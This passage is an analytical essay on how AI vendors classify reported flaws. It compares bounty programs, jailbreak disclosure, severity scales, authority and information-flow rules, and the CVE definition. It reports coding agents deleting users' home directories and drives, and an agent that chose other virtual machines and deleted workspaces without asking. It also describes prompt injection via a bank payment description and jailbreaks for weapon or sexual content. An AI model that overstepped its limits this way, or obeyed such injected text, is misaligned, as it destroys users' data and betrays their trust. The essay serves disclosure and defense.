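The rule should cover customers even when an attacker takes nothing from their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant of Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send someone €0.02 and hide instructions in the payment description. When the recipient asked the assistant for their recent transactions, it read the description and delivered a personalized phishing message. Google had dismissed a comparable attack on Gemini as social engineering. Bunq worked with Blue41 to secure its assistant,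 which makes sense because customers have good reason to trust what they read in their bank's app.

An operator may also be responsible for what its assistant tells people when no one has attacked it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline had no such policy and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable. The ruling makes it risky for an operator to blame the model for a false answer. It doesn't establish that a company must honor a price a customer got by manipulating its assistant, because Moffatt had asked an honest question.

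The words "anything that we have not permitted" work only if the operator has decided what it permits. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises businesses to list every action their chatbot can perform and to ask how it verifies the person requesting it. The advice draws on the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. De Ceukelaire found that some of them identified customers by the sender's address on an email, which anyone can forge, so a stranger could pass as a customer. Such a list would have shown the travel company that editing a booking included editing its price.

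The operator should also accept reports before working out whether the platform is at fault. Otherwise the vendor may turn a researcher away because a customer built the assistant, and the operator may do the same because the vendor supplied the model. The operator can cut off the assistant's access immediately, then send the vendor the report and the settings the assistant was using when the attack worked.

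## What about people harmed outside the product?

An operator can count itself and its customers as possible victims, but an AI assistant can also hurt people who have never used it. Suppose the office worker jailbreaks the mail assistant again and gets workable guidance on making a weapon or, if the assistant can make pictures, a sexual image of a colleague. The direct effects stay in the worker's own session, so a vendor that applies the test would classify both cases with the page of abuse. Yet Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical after Varonis used it to extract the subject line of an email. The comparison is a little unfair, since a real attacker could have taken far more, but a rule that ranks stolen mail above weapon guidance needs a defense.

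*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Anyone killed in such an attack would be a victim in the ordinary sense, but would probably have no connection to the company that made the model.

### Whom the vendors count

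The victim condition, read literally, covers these people, because it requires only that someone other than the attacker suffers harm. Vendors word it more narrowly. Microsoft's severity table refers to "another user". Three of Google's 2023 criteria require a change to a victim's account, assets or data, and another excludes wrong model output that has no "feasible path to Google or user harm". OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to "user harm". The colleague in the picture may well have an account on the same assistant, but nothing has happened to that account.

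The picture is harder than the weapon guidance to reconcile with a test that is supposed to check for victims, even though a weapon could kill many more people. Weapon guidance hurts nobody until someone builds and uses the weapon, and a reviewer can't name the victims in advance. The picture wrongs one identifiable person, the colleague, when the worker shares it, and arguably as soon as it exists.

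Neither case meets the boundary condition. If dangerous knowledge counted as a power that the vendor had withheld and the worker took without permission, every refusal would be a trust boundary and every jailbreak a vulnerability, including the one that produced the page of abuse.

### Does the test rank harms?

Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant to help a vendor decide who should handle a report and how, not to rank harms, so a report that fails it may be more urgent than one that passes. A security engineer can repair a faulty access check and confirm the fix, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist, and the remedy is usually more model training or a better filter. SecurityWeek quotes Google saying that a reward program isn't "the right format" for content issues, which Google prefers to receive through its products' own feedback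 tools.

Google's further reason is that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a good jailbreak report can lead to a fix fairly quickly, so vendors have more reason to want such reports.

Microsoft's handling of child sexual abuse material is good evidence for the defenders. Microsoft lists it among its content categories but says its security response team is "unable to accept reports of this nature" and directs people to other reporting channels. This restriction clearly doesn't mean that Microsoft considers the material trivial. Microsoft doesn't explain the restriction, but laws against possessing or sending such images are a likely reason.

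OpenAI's terminology also fits this view. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE identifiers, which are used to list software flaws in a public database, to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses. But it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and encourages people to report them through dedicated channels.

This defense works only if there is another channel for serious reports and the people running it take them seriously. Vendors differ a good deal on this.

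### Microsoft's categories have no ratings

Microsoft lists eleven kinds of content-related issue, including sexual content, hate speech, inappropriate language, false information about elections, "malicious uses" and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It classifies each report as in or out of scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. It considers how deep the model's response went, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

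The seriousness of the harm therefore affects whether Microsoft investigates, but its published scale doesn't rank the cases that are "in scope". Weapon guidance and a string of slurs could both qualify, with nothing to show which one Microsoft should deal with first. Its staff presumably don't treat them alike, and Microsoft describes the arrangement as its position "at this stage". But Microsoft publishes its ranking for security flaws, so a researcher can argue that a finding should be ranked higher, while someone reporting a dangerous jailbreak has no published ranking to cite.

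Considering whether content is already available works better for weapons than for pictures. Microsoft's weapons category covers only information that is "not readily available publicly", and Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful answers that were already online. An answer anyone can find with a search engine gives a would-be attacker little help. But Google's exclusion has a weakness even for weapons, because a model might combine scattered public facts into something much more useful than any one of them. Microsoft's malicious-use category covers this case because it includes content that "synthesizes" information not widely available.

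The fake sexual image is no less harmful to the colleague because other software could have made it. Google could have called this harm "already possible with other tools", but that may show only that the product adds no new capability. Microsoft's sexual content category covers sexual violence, exploitation and graphic material without distinguishing real people from invented ones. The colleague's case probably fits that category, but only because of what the image shows.

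### OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety program but pays for some of them in private. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. A team that needed several prompts could earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened that April, offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five questions with one prompt, from a clean chat and without triggering moderation.

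On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial success. The aim is still to defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge". Researchers apply on a rolling basis and must sign a nondisclosure agreement if accepted.

The reward is strong evidence that OpenAI doesn't treat its exclusion of jailbreaks as a judgment about harm. It is more than six times the $7,500 maximum that press reports gave for the public safety program, and it exceeds the $30,000 that Pogorelec reported as the usual limit on base payments for critical security flaws. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the first two rewarded findings in the public safety program earned an average of $500.

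The design also weakens the argument that forbidden text is too hard to grade. OpenAI chose the questions in advance, so a researcher can demonstrate success without hurting anyone, and a reviewer doesn't have to guess what a reader might do with the answers. But fixing the questions also narrows the challenge. A jailbreak that produced one very dangerous answer might earn only a partial award, and one that produced the colleague's picture would not qualify.

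Invited testers can also get a quick response. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of OpenAI's model with its biological classifiers, the filters around the model, switched off. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. An updated variant then refused every request in the test. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused them from the start, so the filters had been blocking requests that the model alone would rarely have refused. By comparison, Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, though changing an unreleased model is easier than repairing a product already in use.

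### Researchers without an invitation

A researcher outside these programs may find nobody to take a report of a dangerous jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak at the address the company gave for model issues. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report without saying so, but the researcher had no way to know.

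Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's 2025 terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's biology program bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, a participant may not be free to warn the other companies. Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working biology jailbreak could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and ask that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has had time to fix the problem.

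Anthropic has shown that a more open channel is possible. Its program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, without a nondisclosure agreement, and lets researchers warn other vendors, but it pays nothing. Anthropic set it up after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, days after the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to that pressure because the biology program remains closed. By cutting off access, the government treated a jailbreak as more urgent than vendors treat most security vulnerabilities.

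### The UK's advice on safeguard bypasses

The UK government has considered borrowing methods from security disclosure without calling every jailbreak a security flaw. On September 2, 2025, its AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, which uses the term "safeguard bypass" and examines how far cybersecurity practice can help. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that the two bodies developed principles for bounty and disclosure programs, drawing partly on AISI's experience of helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents.

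Their first piece of advice is that developers need mature security management and an established process for responsible disclosure before they invite reports of bypasses. Otherwise they might mishandle what comes in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further recommendations:

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
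- review the system internally and deal with the first weaknesses before launching the program
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them

The two bodies broadly welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had started. They also warned that sorting reports could be expensive and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

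OpenAI's fixed set of questions meets the first of the listed recommendations well. The UK bodies left open how public a program should be, so their advice doesn't settle the dispute over invitations and secrecy. They also left open how to judge the severity of a bypass, especially when nobody knows where the model will be used. A bypass that matters little in a homework helper could matter a great deal in an agent with access to laboratory equipment. Anthropic has since published a severity framework, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

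The defense of the test is therefore strongest for biology at OpenAI, where jailbreaks have their own reviewers and standard of proof, and a large reward. It is much weaker for the colleague in the picture, because none of these bounties covers that harm and Microsoft's list provides for an investigation but no rating. Sending such a report away from the security team is reasonable only if somebody else is responsible for acting on it.

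### When there is no attacker

An assistant can also do serious damage without an attacker. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) records a user's report that Google's Antigravity, while trying to clear a project's cache in November 2025, deleted everything on the user's D: drive. The user recovered little of it, and Google said it was investigating. In the same database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in Shumer's home directory during a cleanup task.

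OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had tried to create a temporary home folder by redirecting the setting that identifies the home folder, and had deleted the real one by "honest mistake". The deletions happened most often when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox.

The test doesn't help much here because both of its conditions assume an attacker. The user wrote and submitted the instruction to tidy a folder, gave the agent its permissions, and lost the files. Nobody gained any access. A reviewer who treated the user as the attacker would find no other victim and might close the report as self-inflicted, which would be absurd because the user only wanted the folder tidied.

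A limit can matter even when there is no attacker. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal case at OpenAI in which a user approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted coding workspaces. The user's instructions set the limit but no software enforced it, so a vendor would probably call this unreliable behavior rather than a breached boundary.

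OpenAI's safety program can accept such a report anyway. One of its categories covers an OpenAI agent that performs a potentially harmful action not listed elsewhere, provided the report shows "plausible and material harm". This category doesn't require an attacker, and the 50% reproducibility threshold applies only to third-party prompt injection. An erased home directory is material harm. OpenAI could object that the user chose full access without a sandbox, though the program's announcement doesn't exclude such cases. Proof may be a bigger obstacle, because a researcher who can't make the agent repeat its mistake has only an account of a single incident.

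Ordinary software companies also separate data-loss bugs from security vulnerabilities, and they can still treat data loss as an emergency. OpenAI investigated the deletions whether or not anyone had reported them through a bounty program. A sandbox that kept the agent inside its project folder could have prevented these accidents, and it would also improve security by limiting what a stranger's hidden instruction could destroy.

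## Would another criterion sort these cases better?

The victim and trust-boundary test clearly rules out the office worker's page of abuse and accepts the stranger's email. It works less well for the contractor who asks a shared assistant for everyone's salary and the customer who changes a booking to $0, because those answers depend on what a vendor has documented and on whether a business counts as a user. The alternatives are a rule about authority, a rule about the flow of information, and broader definitions that accept more findings from the start.

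### A rule about authority

Under an *authority rule*, a finding is a security vulnerability if at least one person whose text caused the assistant to take an action was not authorized to cause that action. Actions include opening, changing and sending data, and showing it to someone.

This rule is an adaptation, not a published standard. It applies Hardy's account of the confused deputy to written instructions. Its closest published relative comes from Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, who define four properties that every secure action must have:

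- source authorization: the instruction came from an authenticated source
- task alignment: the agent is pursuing a permitted objective
- action alignment: the action serves that objective
- data isolation: information moves only between parties with permission to share it

The four properties classify self-jailbreaks differently from the vendors and would count many of them as security violations. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a jailbreak passes source authorization, because an authenticated user wrote it, but fails task alignment, because the user wants something the agent may never do. The authority rule leaves out task alignment, so it excludes the page of abuse as long as "authorized" refers to access and powers, not to content rules.

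The authority rule also covers cases that source authorization misses, because it mainly tests whether the requester has permission to use the resource. The contractor has logged in and is an authenticated source, but has no right to the salaries. Siu and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which an employee asks an agent for all salaries and the agent can open a personnel database that the employee can't. They call this a violation of source authorization, yet by their formal definition the employee satisfies that property. The violation shows up only in their permission graph, which records who may use which resource.

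Outside text raises a similar problem. In another example, a cooking assistant reads a recipe website that tells it which payment card to use. They consider this a violation even though buying ingredients serves the user's task. But their formula allows untrusted text to cause any action that serves the task, so source authorization would not stop the payment. Under the authority rule, a user who says "follow this recipe" lets the recipe's writer set the oven temperature but not choose the card.

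Clicked links are easy to classify this way. In Reprompt and SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the prompt and had no right to search the victim's data, so it doesn't matter that the victim's click submitted it. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons also had no right to save memories in a reader's account. The rule needs an exception for jailbreaks that a user knowingly copies from a forum, or the person who posted the text would count as an attacker.

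The authority rule also gives a more consistent answer for shared assistants. If the company has not allowed contractors to see salaries, the payroll request is a vulnerability whether the assistant uses the payroll manager's account or a shared one. The rule doesn't determine who should fix the problem, though with a shared account that would probably be the company.

The $0 booking is even easier to classify. It is a vulnerability because customers may change their travel dates but not their prices, regardless of whether the travel company counts as a "user other than the attacker".

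### What the authority rule needs

A reviewer who applies the authority rule needs to know who wrote the text that caused the action, and the wording of an instruction won't reveal this. Siu and colleagues came up with an innocent scenario for each of the 45 injected tasks in two standard test suites. For example, an instruction to send someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could come from a user applying for a visa through an agency.

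Siu and colleagues describe two functions that would supply the answer. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a given action, and the other traces each input to its source. They present both as ideals, because a system would have to infer the cause of an action from the workings of a neural network.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe a cautious way around this. Their agent, FIDES, labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness and confidentiality. In the more detailed version, one label lists everyone who could have written the data and another lists everyone who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, the result's possible writers include everyone on either document's list, but its permitted readers include only people who may read both. FIDES assumes that anything in the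 model's context could have influenced what the model does next, so it doesn't have to work out which sentence the model obeyed.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, one of the two test suites that Siu and colleagues examined. Its labels are better at preventing attacks than at proving them afterward, because they only show what might have caused an action, and that would include a harmless email in the context.

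A bounty report reviewer has an easier job, because they can delete the stranger's text and run the test again. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes AttriGuard, a defense that automates a similar check. It reruns the agent with a weakened version of what the agent read and blocks any action that does not recur.

The other requirement is a stated permission for each person, which many companies don't have. Agents are authorized largely in ordinary language, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) calls inherently ambiguous. In that study, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authorization 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This suggests that the limits were often unclear or easy to miss, though it doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate.

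The authority rule can only apply limits that someone has already set. If a company adopts OpenClaw's policy of shared authority, the contractor is allowed to have the agent do anything it can, so the payroll request is not a vulnerability.

Individually permitted actions can also combine to produce an unauthorized result. Suppose a company lets the contractor ask for the team's total pay and for the total without the payroll manager. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the manager's salary. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that checking each action separately cannot guarantee that the combined result is authorized. For some violations, a reviewer could not blame any single sequence of actions.

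### Noninterference

Computer science has a stricter rule, noninterference, that doesn't require anyone to find the instruction that caused an action. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the concept. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can affect what is later visible to the other.

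For an AI assistant, noninterference means that what a protected party sees must not depend on a less trusted party's input. Let V(t, u) be what the protected party sees when trusted people supply t and untrusted people supply u. Noninterference requires V(t, u) = V(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

A summarizer can't satisfy this equation and still be useful. The worker needs different summaries of an email about a meeting at three and one about a meeting at four, but an assistant that satisfied the equation would have to give the same summary of every email. Noninterference therefore flags honest emails as well as the stranger's attack. It also flags ordinary bookings along with the $0 one, because a travel company's records have to change when customers ask for different trips.

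The rule has a counterpart that protects secrets, under which what a less trusted party sees must not depend on protected data. *SPA* (2026) describes the two rules as the integrity and confidentiality sides of information-flow control. The confidentiality rule fits the summarizer case much better. In normal use, the stranger receives nothing, whatever the worker's mailbox contains, but during the attack the stranger receives the worker's messages, which violates the rule. The payroll request also violates it if someone has specified that salaries are secret from the contractor.

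Even this version is too strict for an assistant that has to share some information with outsiders. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference for similar reasons, because enforcing it would stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible once it had read something confidential. FIDES enforces a weaker property that blocks direct transfers of secret data, though an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses.

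Dongol's alternative, *relative security*, compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and software controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell apart two possible values of the user's data, they could also do so using the imaginary agent, even if they had to send it a different message.

Suppose an attacker emails the calendar assistant "send your calendar" and it obeys. Dongol counts the agent as secure against this attack because the attacker could have learned the same thing by sending a genuine meeting request. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, the agent fails, because no honest request would have produced the code. Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents, and a computer checked the proofs.

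Relative security is an improvement for emails and web pages, but it covers only part of what vendors have to judge. Dongol assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so vendors can't use the rule to assess the contractor or the travel customer, who typed their requests themselves. The rule also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply when an attacker makes an agent delete a mailbox but learns nothing. It doesn't apply to an agent whose model chooses every action as it goes, either, because there is no fixed plan for the imaginary agent to follow.

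### The CVE definition

The CVE Program, whose public list of software flaws includes EchoLeak and SearchLeak, has a broader definition of a vulnerability than the vendors' AI rules. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also refers to conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

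The word "implicit" in the definition weakens the argument that nobody can breach a boundary the vendor never promised. For example, Antigravity's setting for access to secret files could count as an implicit policy despite Google's list of known issues. The definition also doesn't require a victim other than the attacker. One example of a security impact is an increase in the attacker's access.

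The stranger's email clearly qualifies, and the payroll request probably does if the assistant lends the contractor the manager's access. The $0 booking damages the integrity of the travel company's records, but it may not stem from a vulnerability in Copilot Studio. The rules advise against blaming a product for well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to its default settings. If the travel company chose to let its agent edit prices, Microsoft could rely on that advice.

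The CVE Program says insecure defaults should normally count as vulnerabilities, especially if the behavior is surprising or poorly documented. This supports Costello's case against ServiceNow, whose agents could recruit one another by default. But the rules allow an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, so ServiceNow could reply that it has since improved its documentation.

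A self-jailbreak probably doesn't qualify. Under the rules, a way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count. The rules don't mention model refusals, so applying this clause to jailbreaks is an inference. A researcher could also invoke its exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques, since people keep finding new ways to phrase forbidden requests. The better reason to exclude a self-jailbreak is that the page of abuse doesn't affect anyone's access or data.

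The CVE Program gives little specific guidance on AI. Its rules on identifying vulnerabilities and assigning identifiers mention AI once, to forbid basing a decision solely on the type of technology. In October 2025, the program's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive identifiers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group thought that most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA likewise argues that a model under attack is often working as designed while the application around it fails to control access.

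Flaws in applications do receive identifiers. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists a flaw in the software development service GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue's contents. But vendors differ in when they assign identifiers. OpenAI generally does so only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers, whereas Microsoft assigned them to EchoLeak and SearchLeak even though it fixed both on its servers.

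The CVE process has a clear advantage over a bounty program because the vendor doesn't always make the final decision. Organizations called CNAs assign CVE identifiers, and the vendor is often the CNA for its own products. But if a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide whether a vulnerability exists. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should lean toward assigning an identifier.

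An identifier gives people a common name for a flaw, but it doesn't oblige a vendor to fix anything or pay anyone. A researcher whose report a vendor has dismissed would therefore gain recognition but not necessarily a patch.

### One process for every kind of flaw

The broadest alternative is to accept reports of AI flaws whether or not they meet the definition of a vulnerability. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a single coordinated process for reporting AI flaws of every kind. It would accept reports of the fake sexual image of a colleague and the agent that deletes its user's files, neither of which fits the victim and boundary test. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues more narrowly for sharing information about attacks, such as poisoned training data, that it treats as outside the CVE system.

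The table compares the criteria on the four cases, assuming that in the payroll request the assistant can open the folder and the contractor can't.

| | Victim and boundary test | Authority rule | Noninterference | CVE definition | Coordinated reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreak | No | No | No | Probably not | Accepted |
| Stranger's email | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an honest email also breaks the rule | Yes | Accepted |
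| Payroll request | Depends on what the vendor and company have documented | Yes, if the company has not let contractors see salaries | Yes, if salaries are secret from the contractor | Probably, unless the company knowingly shared the access | Accepted |
| $0 booking | Yes for the operator, doubtful for the platform | Yes | Yes, but an honest booking also breaks the rule | Harmful, but perhaps not a flaw in the platform | Accepted |
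| Origin of the rule | Vendors' published policies, put into common terms | Adaptation | Published in 1982, adapted to AI assistants | Published, current version from 2026 | Published proposal from 2025 |

The authority rule sorts these four cases best, but partly because it assumes somebody has written down the permissions. If the company had never said who may see salaries, a reviewer would be no better off than under the existing test. Coordinated reporting accepts all four cases, so it doesn't sort them, and its value depends on what happens after a report arrives.

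Broad coverage would help most with serious reports that currently have nowhere to go. A shared process could have made sure someone read Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, and could have passed it to other companies whose models had the same weakness.

The drawback is the number of reports. Teams are already struggling with AI-assisted bug hunting, according to notes from a July forum (CVE Program, 2026). Some participants said submissions had increased tenfold or more. Many submissions were well written but showed no security impact, or ignored whom a product was designed to trust. Participants named sorting and checking reports as the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout.

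Most of those reports concerned ordinary software flaws that people had found with AI, so they don't show how many complaints about AI behavior a broader process would receive. The number could well be higher, because finding a software flaw usually takes some skill even with AI's help, while anyone can get a chatbot to say something objectionable and send in a screenshot.

The number of confirmed flaws is growing too. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported an average of 174 new CVE entries a day early in the year, up from 132 in 2025. One forecast put the total for 2026 at 70,135, compared with 48,171 the year before. These figures exclude rejected reports, which reviewers also have to read.

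A severity scale would let vendors handle the worst reports before trivial ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a standard scale is necessary for a problem that nobody will ever fully solve. Anthropic's framework for cyber jailbreaks is a start, but a general scale would have to compare weapon guidance with a fake picture of a real person, which is much harder than comparing two data leaks.

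A coordinator with a broad process could still use a narrow rule internally, accepting all four cases and then using the authority rule to send the email, payroll and booking reports to security engineers and the page of abuse to the people who handle content. Companies could make this easier by publishing the permissions that the rule requires, since one speaker at the CVE forum said that better project documentation improves the findings AI tools produce. Someone would still have to read each report at least once, though, and the forum's participants were already struggling to keep up with that work.
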